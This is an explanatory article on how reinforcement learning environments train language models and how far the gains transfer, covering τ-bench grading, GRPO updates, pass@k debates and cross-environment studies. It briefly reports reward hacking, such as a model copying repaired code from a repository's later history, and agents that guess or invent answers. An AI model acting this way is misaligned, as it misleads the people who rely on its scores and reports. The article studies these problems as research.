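# Transfer from reinforcement learning environments to real-world economic tasks for language models

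## How reinforcement learning environments train language models, and what transfer means

A large language model first learns by predicting the next word in a large amount of text, a stage called pre-training. Companies then train it further, and since OpenAI's o1 model of 2024, a growing part of this later training has been reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an update to the model makes the behaviour that led to higher scores more likely. An RL environment is a set of tasks together with the simulated world, tools and grader the model needs to attempt them. Examples include a code repository with a failing test and a working copy of a shopping site. A model that works in steps, calling tools and reading the results, is called an agent. Companies pay for environments because they want models that can do real programming and office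 work. Whether the training produces such models depends on transfer, which is a change that training causes in performance on tasks unlike the training tasks.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later of Safe Superintelligence, described a puzzle about transfer in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He observed that models do very well on hard tests, yet their economic effect lags far behind. In his example, a programmer asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second bug. When the programmer asks it to fix that one, it brings back the first, and the programmer can go back and forth between the two.

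Sutskever offered two possible explanations for why models score well on tests but do disappointing work elsewhere. The first, which he called whimsical, is that RL makes models too single-minded, so they miss basic things. The second is that people have to choose which RL environments to build, whereas pre-training used all the available text. He thinks people who want good scores at release inadvertently take ideas for environments from the tests. This would explain the gap if models also generalize poorly.

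Sutskever compared two programming students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel agreed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever said that models are like the first student, only more so. He referred to what the second student has only as "it", and the comparison doesn't establish whether 10,000 hours of more varied practice would have served the first student better. Patel raised two possible remedies: companies could keep widening the range of environments, or look for a training method that helps models carry more of what they learn from one environment to the next.

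These are conjectures about the models of late 2025, and Sutskever offered no experiments to support them. They lead to different predictions. If RL itself narrows a model, the model should get worse at ordinary things after RL in any environment. If the choice of environments is the cause, gains should shrink as a test looks less like the training, and a wider choice should help. Researchers have since run experiments on alternating bugs and gathered evidence on environments modelled on tests. Opinion has also shifted. In September 2026, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, that a lasting gap between simulation and reality was unlikely, because generalization from RL already shows up in practice, though Millidge gave no figures.

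### The parts of an environment

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built *τ-bench* as a test, but a training environment has the same parts. In one of the benchmark's customer-support tasks, a second language model plays the customer, Mei Davis, following an instruction that the agent never sees. Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. She is also in debt, sad and very brief.

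The agent has a policy document and 15 tools, seven of which change the shop's records. The records cover 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent can reach them only through the tools. The policy allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so Davis can't have both. The agent has to find this out, look up the prices, tell her that the return is worth $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and process the return. Each tool call or message is an action, and each response is an observation. A trajectory is the full sequence of actions and observations in one attempt.

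When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the one final state that counts as correct. It also searches the agent's messages for the two sums. If both checks succeed, the reward is 1. Otherwise it is 0. The tone of the conversation and the number of wasted steps don't affect the reward.

This kind of grading is inexpensive and repeatable, but it can pass bad work and fail good work. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could process the return without asking Davis to confirm, which breaks the policy, and still earn a 1. The opposite happened in *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025), a successor in which the simulated customer also has tools. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy, got the customer a better result and failed the task. Some tasks also contained errors,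 and *SEATauBench* (2026), an adaptation to Southeast Asian languages, uses retail and airline tasks that other researchers had corrected that year. Grading errors make benchmark scores inaccurate, and during training they also change the model.

Other environments use different graders. Coding environments usually run unit tests, small programs that check whether the code does what it should, and mathematics environments usually check for an exact match with the known answer. When a task has many acceptable answers, a model can grade the attempt against a rubric, a list of specific criteria. Model graders handle open-ended work better, but Anthropic warns that they can give the same work different grades and need to be calibrated against human judges.

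Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment companies for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, and found that the industry building these environments was young. Mathematics and coding came first, and office workflows, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records, were growing quickly. Interviewees said a task cost $200 to $2,000. A copy of a website cost around $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product like Slack could cost about $300,000. At these prices nobody simulates the whole economy, so developers have to choose what to simulate, which is the choice Sutskever worried about. The interviewees' main concern about quality was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for instance by looking up the repaired code in a repository's later history.

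### One training update in numbers

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used way of turning scores into training. DeepSeek's researchers introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods train a second model, a value function, to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO does without one. It runs several attempts at the same task and measures each against the group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

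Suppose the agent attempts the Davis task eight times. In two attempts, it returns the bottle and quotes both sums. In three it processes the exchange instead, in two it quotes only one sum, and in one it gives up after an error message. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards differ, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58.

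The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The update raises the probability of the tokens the model wrote in the two successful attempts and lowers the probability of those in the six failures, in proportion to the advantages. Other terms in the formula limit how much a single update can change the model. After the update, the model is a little more likely to look up both prices and then return the bottle.

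Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. The attempts that left out one sum get the same negative advantage as the one that gave up. If one of the successful attempts looked up the same order twice, the useless second lookup gets +1.73. That alone doesn't teach the model to repeat lookups. If three of the six failures contain the same useless lookup, their advantages of −0.58 each add up to about −1.73, which roughly cancels the +1.73. Training reinforces a bad habit only if it is more common in successful attempts than in failed ones, but it doesn't discourage a habit that is equally common in both.

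The strength of the update depends on how the group splits:

| Successes out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model doesn't change, because the method learns only from differences within a group. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, with rewards of 0 and 1, the update is the contrast between the average successful and the average failed attempt, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For k successes in G attempts, that multiplier is √(k(G − k)) ÷ G, which is largest for an even split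 and zero when all attempts succeed or all fail.

Groups in which every attempt gets the same result are common. If the model solves a task with probability p, all G attempts get the same result with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a task it solves 5% of the time, this happens in about 66% of groups of eight, nearly always because every attempt failed. With 64 attempts, the figure drops below 4%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates and found that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update.

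*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, addressed this by discarding groups of attempts that all succeeded or all failed, and sampling more tasks until the batch was full. This was the last of five changes to plain GRPO, and it raised the model's score on a mathematics contest from 42 to 50 points. Environment builders address the same problem by choosing tasks close to what a model can already do. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model already solves at least 2–3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%.

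Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. The division gives extra weight to tasks the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves, so one GRPO variant drops it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that without the division, questions with only a few correct answers count for less, and those may be the valuable ones. By Bay and Yearick's formulas, a group with one success in eight gets an update 66% as strong as an evenly split group's if the division is kept, and 44% as strong if it is dropped.

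Software failures can also distort training updates. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a project that trained a model to paint watercolours by writing code. When the rendering software timed out, the grader returned zero, as if the painting were bad. In the Davis example, a third correct attempt should get +1.29, but if the server crashes and records a zero, it gets −0.58 and the update pushes the model away from a correct solution. The watercolour project's developer fixed the problem by leaving attempts affected by such failures out of the group.

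Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given examples, without trial and error, so one good trajectory is enough and there is no need to compare attempts. Barber and Denain report that labs use it where good trajectories are easy to get but a reliable grader isn't, and that environments often supply the examples. Labs usually use SFT and reinforcement learning in sequence. DeepSeek's researchers started from a model that had already been through SFT, ran GRPO with 64 attempts per question, and raised its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

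### Four distances of transfer

When a model improves by training in an environment such as the simulated shop above, how far that improvement has transferred depends on what stays the same between training and test.

The shortest step in transfer is to new tasks in the same environment, with different customers and orders but the same tools, policy and kind of grader. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the easier tasks of WebShop, a simulated online shop, and its success rate on the harder ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%. Even within one environment, though, the wording of a task can greatly affect success. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a calendar environment in which agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the task gave each calendar's exact identifier, but about 40% when it described the same calendars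 in ordinary words. That comparison involved no training.

A new environment changes the tools, observations and rules together. The shop model might have to move through a simulated house or search the web. A test is held-in if it uses an environment the model trained in, and held-out otherwise. When Xi and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on BabyAI, a grid-world game, its score there rose by about 22 points, but its held-out score on WebShop fell from 28.6% to 10.3%.

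Papers use the word "generalization" both for transfer between similar tasks and for transfer between different domains. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) distinguish between transfer from Amazon shopping to eBay shopping and transfer from shopping to mathematics. They say that much of the published evidence for generalization from RL is of the first kind. In DeepSeekMath, "out-of-domain" meant other mathematics benchmarks.

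Benchmarks built to resemble a job are a further step from the training environment. Their designers pick tasks because workers do them, and a good score is supposed to be evidence of how well a model would perform in the occupation. Such a benchmark may still be technically quite close to a training environment. For example, τ-bench resembles a support desk, but a model trained on a near copy of it would need very little transfer to do well. Calling a benchmark job-like describes what it is meant to represent, so its similarity to the training environment has to be checked separately.

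The furthest transfer is to paid work. The customers are real, the records contain mistakes nobody planned, and the instructions may leave out something important. Nobody has designed the task to have exactly one correct outcome. The person paying decides whether the work is good enough, and may care about things no grader measured, such as whether a colleague can maintain the code next year.

Measuring transfer at any of these distances requires comparing the same model with and without the training, on the same test. Xi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues can do this because they train the models themselves, at sizes of 3 to 8 billion parameters, in text games and simple simulations. Outsiders don't know which environments were used to train the frontier models that people use at work, so a high score on a job-like benchmark may come from transfer, from training on an environment that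 closely resembles the benchmark, or from pre-training. The evidence that training caused an improvement is therefore strongest for short distances and small models, and most of the evidence about paid work lacks this comparison.

### One success, any success, every success

Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so studies report three measures. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all k do. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Over three attempts, its pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%, while its pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Pass@k is useful for programming with a good test suite, because the programmer can keep an attempt that passes, but a customer service agent can't repeat a conversation and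 keep the best version, so pass@1 and pass^k are more relevant there.

Studies average these measures over many tasks, and an average pass@1 doesn't show how consistently an agent solves each one. An agent that always solves one task and never solves another has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does an agent that solves both half the time. Pass^3 is 50% for the first agent and 12.5% for the second. In Yao and colleagues' tests in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. GPT-4o therefore solved some tasks reliably and others only sometimes or never.

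## From mathematics and coding problems to other subjects

In 2025, three research groups tested how RL on mathematics, coding and other problems with checkable answers affects a model's other abilities. Their conclusions range from broad gains to small losses, and much of the difference comes from which model they started with and how they measured the change.

### One model, trained by RL and by imitation

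Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained the same model in two ways on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. The model was Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that had been through pre-training only. For RL they used GRPO, with 16 attempts per problem and a reward for a correct final answer. For SFT, a larger model wrote out solutions, and the 14-billion-parameter model learned to imitate the ones that reached the right answer. These are the scores in percent:

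| Test | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics tests, average | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
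| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

After RL the model did better on every test. After SFT it was much better at mathematics, science and planning, but worse at programming, healthcare and all four tests that need little reasoning. A likely reason is that RL reinforces what the model already tends to write, while SFT trains it to imitate another model's text. Huan and colleagues asked both versions to write a resignation email, then counted the words that the original model would have ranked differently. The RL version's response had 14 such words. The SFT version's had 158, many of them words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which suit working through a mathematics problem more than writing an email.

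To compare models, the researchers defined a Transferability Index. The relative gain on a test is (score after − score before) ÷ score before, and the index is:

index = 100 × average relative gain on the other tests ÷ average relative gain on the mathematics tests

The RL model scored 79.6 on other reasoning tests and 29.3 on tests that need little reasoning, while the SFT model scored 68.6 and −41.2. These figures can mislead because a test with a low starting score can dominate the average. The RL model's relative gain on ACPBench was 511%, against 7% to 37% on the other three reasoning tests. Without ACPBench, its 79.6 drops to about 15, and without CoQA, its 29.3 drops to about 5. ACPBench was a multiple-choice test here, and the original model's score of 10.7% is lower than guessing would usually earn. The original model probably didn't give its answers in the expected form, and both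 kinds of training fixed that. The index can also be high for models that learned little mathematics. A second SFT version, trained on shorter solutions, scored 741.5 on other reasoning mainly because its mathematics gain was so small.

Huan and colleagues also computed the index for public models. On tests that need little reasoning, all nine SFT models had a negative index and five of six RL models had a positive one. But all the RL models started from models that had only been pre-trained, while seven of the nine SFT models started from models that could already follow instructions and so had more ability to lose. The controlled comparison is better evidence, and it counts against the idea that RL by itself makes a model worse at ordinary tasks.

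### Losses in finance and medicine

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It compared 18 public RL models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with their pre-RL versions on 16 tests. On average, pass@1 rose 2.87 points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell 3.19 points in the others. Results varied widely across models. Six improved outside their training subjects, and eight got worse even inside them.

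Because those models differed in many ways, the researchers ran their own experiment. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of its much larger R1. They ran GRPO separately on 40,000 mathematics problems, 40,000 coding problems and 40,000 questions from other subjects. Mathematics training raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 17.5% to 20.3%. It barely changed the results on legal questions, and it lowered the score on a finance test from 52.0% to 44.7% and on the medical test MedQA from 26.1% to 23.3%. Training on the other subjects improved mathematics but lowered the finance score more than mathematics training did, to 41.4%.

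Hu and colleagues attribute this to the kind of reasoning each subject requires. Mathematics and code both proceed by fixed logical steps, so practice in one helps with the other, whereas law, finance and medicine need background knowledge and judgment. They also say the result doesn't depend on the starting model, but one of their runs suggests otherwise. When they trained Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics, it gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 points elsewhere. Its MedQA score rose from 20.1% to 53.5%. Mathematics problems can't have taught it that much medicine, so it had probably learned to work through a question and state its answer clearly.

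That would also explain most of the conflict with Huan and colleagues. A model fresh from pre-training still has to learn general habits that help in nearly every subject, such as thinking before answering and finishing with a definite answer. Hu and colleagues' small Qwen model had already learned these habits from R1, so RL taught it skills more specific to mathematics, and its performance in other subjects fell slightly.

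### Which subjects gain from the others

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) varied both the training subject and the test subject. They took 3,000 problems from each of six subjects: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", in which the model predicts a program's output or input without running it. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on each subject alone and on all six together.

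Scores in mathematics, code and science improved after training on other subjects. Scores in logic, simulation and tables improved mainly after training on their own problems, although the larger model gained a little on tables from other subjects. For each run, the researchers kept the version with the best average over all the tests. This should favour transfer, so the lack of it in logic is stronger evidence than it would otherwise be. Their explanation is that pre-training text contains a great deal of mathematics, code and science, and that RL on almost anything brings this knowledge out. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of each subject the pre-training text contained. Training on other subjects improved scores on easy tests, but it helped much less on harder ones and hardly at all on the hardest.

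Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who owns the zebra, are the clearest example. Three public 7-billion-parameter models trained with RL on mathematics or science scored 1% or less on them. A model of the same size that Cheng and colleagues trained on all six subjects, including such puzzles, scored 39.4%.

When trained on a harder selection of mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored higher on AIME, a difficult school competition (21.7% instead of 15.8%), but lower on basic programming tasks (73.1% instead of 82.3%). Training on all six subjects together worked about as well as training on each alone, and sometimes better. Hu and colleagues also tried a mixture, and their model got worse at mathematics. However, their later runs on mathematics alone scored about 73% on one test where their main run scored 87%, so the scores may not be comparable.

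All three studies found that mathematics training helps with programming. Their results differ for subjects such as medicine, where the changes were mostly small and depended on the model and the test. Together, the results fit Sutskever's second explanation (the choice of environments matters) better than his first (RL narrows a model whatever it trains on). But nearly all the tests require either one short answer or a program, so they measure transfer between exam subjects, which is much easier than transfer to a job.

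### New abilities or more reliable ones

RL might teach a model new abilities, or it might only make the model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Researchers have debated this mainly using pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They reason that pass@k at large k shows what a model can do at all.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models (the same models before RL) overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's successful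 solutions to 25 of the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved in one set, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded that RL makes a model find correct solutions more often but doesn't take it beyond what its base model can already do.

A small example shows how two curves can cross. Suppose half the problems on a test are ordinary and half are hard. The base model solves an ordinary problem on 30% of attempts and a hard one on 1%. After RL, it solves an ordinary problem on 60% of attempts and a hard one on 0.01%. For a problem solved with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and averaging over the two halves gives:

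| Attempts (k) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 30.0% |
| 4 | 40.0% | 48.7% |
| 8 | 51.0% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 73.7% | 50.3% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 51.3% |

The RL model looks twice as good with one attempt, but the curves cross between seven and eight attempts because the RL model soon solves nearly all the ordinary problems and then gains almost nothing from further attempts.

GRPO could produce this result. If a model solves a hard problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success and cause no update. Meanwhile, training on ordinary problems keeps changing the model, and if this makes it less likely to solve the hard ones, little corrects it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) starts from the same difficulty and argues that curriculum RL, which presents training problems in a planned order, can take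 a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

Another reply is that most RL runs are too short. Cheng and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a small model for much longer and reported solutions its base model didn't find even in many attempts, especially in areas where the base model was weak. Cheng and colleagues' own results are mixed. On AIME, their 7-billion-parameter model fell behind its base at 64 attempts, but their 32-billion-parameter model never did. On zebra puzzles, RL extended what both models could solve. In the 7-billion-parameter model's run, pass@k for the largest k fell sharply over the first 160 steps and then slowly rose, so a short run may end near that low point.

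### The dispute in 2026

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested whether the published crossings were more than chance. Among nine public RL models under the usual limits on answer length, only one showed a statistically supported crossing, and that support disappeared after correcting for testing several models. The length limit affected the results because base models write longer answers, so more of them get cut off. For one model, there was no crossing at a limit of 8,000 tokens, one without statistical support at 16,000, and a well-supported one at 32,000.

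Yang then used the longest limit on 1,060 competition problems that were new to the test. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base models. One of them was ProRL, which fell behind somewhere between 12 and 63 attempts. The evidence did not support a loss for two models with 7 billion parameters. Longer training therefore didn't keep ProRL from falling behind in competition mathematics, although the ProRL paper had reported its largest gains in other areas.

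The results for single problems are more informative than the curves. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. On average, RL improved results on hard problems, unlike in the example above. The losses came from the 2–3% of problems that the base model could sometimes solve but on which the RL model settled on one wrong answer. The RL model failed on most of these problems even when Yang gave it up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from.

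In a controlled experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, all four GRPO runs fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096, while a model trained by SFT stayed ahead throughout. Yue and colleagues also found that imitating a stronger model raised the share of problems solved at every number of attempts. Combined with Huan and colleagues' results, this suggests that SFT can widen the range of problems a model solves in the training subject while damaging its other abilities, whereas RL tends to preserve those abilities but lose a few problems in the training subject.

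*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) supports the pessimistic view with a theorem about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), meaning RL on problems with checkable answers. In the theorem, a model is a mixture of strategies, each chosen with some probability, and RL shifts probability towards strategies that succeed more often on average. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, some strategies become less likely. If every strategy is the only one that solves certain problems, then any gain in pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem. The base model can overtake the RL-trained model at large k only if the hardest problems also depend on strategies with below-average success.

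Liu names cases where this fails. For example, if one strategy is at least as good as all the others on every problem, the model can improve without losing anything. A larger limitation is that the theorem assumes a fixed set of strategies and fixes how well each one works. Under that assumption, RL can't create or improve a strategy, so the conclusion that it can't extend a model's abilities partly follows from the set-up. The theorem explains how a loss can arise, but experiments are still needed to show whether real training is limited in this way.

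### What each answer would mean for transfer

If RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, pre-training limits what can transfer. Mathematics training could then improve programming, which the model has read a lot about, but would do little to help it follow an accounting procedure used at only one company.

Even if RL does teach new abilities, they may not transfer to other subjects. Cheng and colleagues' best evidence of a new ability comes from zebra puzzles, which are logic problems, and logic was one of the subjects that gained least from training on other subjects. A company might therefore be able to teach a model an unfamiliar kind of work, but only by building an environment for it. Whether or not RL teaches new abilities, training on many kinds of tasks matters more than training for a long time on one kind.

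Reliability alone can make a large practical difference. Suppose a job takes 50 steps, every step must be right, and errors are independent. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job on 0.5% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes on about 61%. The second model may have no new ability by Yue and colleagues' standard, since the first would also succeed once in a few hundred attempts. But only the second is much use to an employer.

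### Research mathematics

The strongest evidence that models can go beyond their training problems comes from mathematics research in 2026. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes him as saying he found it "working with Claude", the company's AI model. The article also reports that OpenAI announced in September that a model had helped it solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns equations that describe how fluids move. That announcement led to a dispute over credit.

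Alpöge released the Riemann proof not as a research paper but as code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) describes the proof as unreadable to humans. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge steered the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

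Nobody had a proof before, so Claude can't have memorized one or found the answer in a training environment, which is the usual doubt about high benchmark scores. It is much harder to tell what RL contributed, because Anthropic hasn't published Claude's training data or environments, which may include many Lean proofs, and there is no public comparison with the same model before RL. Claude also worked with a professional mathematician, so the result doesn't show what it would have done alone.

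The proof also does not settle the pass@k dispute. A model needs to find a proof only once, and Lean automatically rejects faulty attempts, so the model can fail many times along the way. Given enough attempts, it might prove a new theorem even if it only combined steps that its base model could occasionally find. The base model's own chance of proving the theorem is far too small to measure.

A program can check a Lean proof, just as it can check answers to the problems used in RL training. This would be true even of a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is vastly harder to prove than a competition problem is to solve. Most office work has no such checker, so a model that has learned to search until a program accepts its answer may have much less of an advantage when the only judge is a client who reads the report once.

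## Training agents in one simulated environment and testing them in others

A model answers both law exams and mathematics problems by writing text, but an agent in a new environment has to deal with unfamiliar commands and responses as well as a new subject. Two detailed studies from early 2026 measured transfer between environments by training a model in one environment at a time and testing it in several others. One found small average gains outside the training environment, and the other found mostly losses.

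### Five environments and two model sizes

Xi and colleagues used five environments, all presented as text. In WebShop, the online shop, the agent can only search and click. In SearchQA, it answers general-knowledge questions using a search engine. In TextCraft, it gathers materials and crafts items, as in the game Minecraft. ALFWorld is a simulated house where the agent finds objects and cleans, heats or moves them. BabyAI is a grid world with tasks as short as walking to a yellow ball.

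The researchers took Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and trained a separate copy of each in each environment, using GRPO with eight attempts per task. Every copy then attempted the test tasks of all five environments eight times. In the table below, each column is a copy of the 7-billion-parameter model, named after its training environment, and each of the first five rows is a test. Scores are averages in percent, and changes are in points:

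| Tested in | No training | Trained in WebShop | Trained in SearchQA | Trained in TextCraft | Trained in ALFWorld | Trained in BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 28.59 | 86.50 | 47.07 | 38.30 | 34.31 | 10.25 |
| SearchQA | 31.19 | 33.28 | 46.12 | 32.19 | 29.59 | 29.41 |
| TextCraft | 33.63 | 40.75 | 35.25 | 80.88 | 36.13 | 39.25 |
| ALFWorld | 26.56 | 24.13 | 16.75 | 31.50 | 92.00 | 28.13 |
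| BabyAI | 67.00 | 79.21 | 80.33 | 77.95 | 72.91 | 88.79 |
| Held-in change | – | +57.91 | +14.93 | +47.25 | +65.44 | +21.79 |
| Average held-out change | – | +4.75 | +5.91 | +6.65 | +3.13 | −3.23 |

Averaged over the five training environments, this model gained about 41 points in the environment it was trained in and 3.44 points in the held-out ones. The smaller model gained about 51 and 3.32 points, so for both models the held-out gain was less than a tenth of the gain in the training environment.

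BabyAI scores rose by 6 to 13 points after training in any of the other environments, which accounts for about 60% of the larger model's total held-out gain. Without BabyAI as a test, that model's average gain would be 1.7 points. On SearchQA and ALFWorld, the average held-out change was slightly negative. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI and TextCraft are easy to transfer to because they need little background knowledge. SearchQA and ALFWorld accept only exact actions and give little feedback. ALFWorld, for example, returns "Nothing happens" after every invalid action, so an agent with the wrong habits can't tell from the response what it should have typed.

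Training transferred much better within a single environment. Agents that trained only on easy tasks improved greatly on hard ones, and they also became quicker. After training on BabyAI's easy tasks, the smaller model needed about 4 turns per task instead of 11. Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks first and hard ones afterwards, but the evidence for this order is modest. It gave the best overall score in five of ten comparisons, and in the others, training on a random mixture or on only one level of difficulty did better.

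### Habits that help and habits that hurt

The largest held-out gain came from training on SearchQA, which raised the larger model's WebShop score by 18.48 points. Before training, the agent tended to paste the customer's whole request into the search box. This returned many irrelevant products, and the agent struggled to find the important details in the long results pages. After training on SearchQA, it searched for the key details and chose the right item. Training on WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only 2.09 points. Perhaps the agent mainly needed to search better in WebShop, while SearchQA also requires it to recognize the right answer.

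Training in BabyAI did the most harm, causing the larger model's collapse in WebShop. Unlike the other four environments, BabyAI includes a list of allowed actions in each observation. Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on this list and could no longer work out valid actions without it. But the smaller model trained with the same list, and its WebShop score rose from 15.30% to 28.36%. Dependence on the list can't fully explain the collapse, then, unless only the larger model became dependent.

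Two Stanford students, Liu and Sjoqvist, tested the explanation in a course report, *How Does Scaffolding Affect Cross-Environment Generalization in LLM RL Fine-Tuning?* They trained the 3-billion-parameter model in BabyAI once with the list and once without it. Both versions scored 1.3% in ALFWorld, the same as the untrained model. This is a weak test because a score that low can hardly fall, and they didn't test WebShop, where the collapse had happened. Their training also raised the BabyAI score by only about 5 points, compared with 25 in Xi and colleagues' experiment.

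In a more informative check, Liu and Sjoqvist removed the list from BabyAI during testing. The model that had trained with the list still scored 27.3%, while the untrained model scored 18.8%, so this small model could manage without the list, at least in BabyAI. They propose that BabyAI instead teaches an agent to act on the nearest plausible object. In one ALFWorld task, an agent that had to heat an apple went to the fridge, found no apple and picked up a potato. The explanation fits the failure well, but it is based on reading a few trajectories.

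In *Gym-V* (2026), a study of environments with images, training a model on one game produced limited gains on others and lowered some scores. The paper offers a similar explanation for the largest losses: training can teach a default strategy that works in one environment but is wrong in another. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) compared six social environments, including bargaining and job interviews, using a 4-billion-parameter model. Training in one environment helped most in others with a similar structure of interaction, while training on arranging calendars caused large drops in bargaining and job interview performance.

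The same training may help one model in a new environment and hurt another. In Xi and colleagues' results, scores changed in the same direction at both model sizes for 14 of the 20 pairs of training and test environments, and in opposite directions for the other six. Some of those reversals may be due to chance, because the test sets contain only 90 to 400 tasks. *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, the version of the study listed at the machine learning conference ICML, calls the transfer "unstable", which describes these results better than the earlier version's "weaker".

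Xi and colleagues also used GPT-5-mini to sort the trained agents' failures into eight types. In every environment, more than 10% of failures involved what they call confirmation bias, in which an agent becomes sure it has the answer and stops checking. An agent trained in ALFWorld and tested on SearchQA also kept repeating nearly the same search. In over a fifth of SearchQA failures, the agent guessed or invented an answer instead of searching for it. In WebShop, agents trained there contradicted or forgot their earlier steps in 4.3% of failures, compared with 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere.

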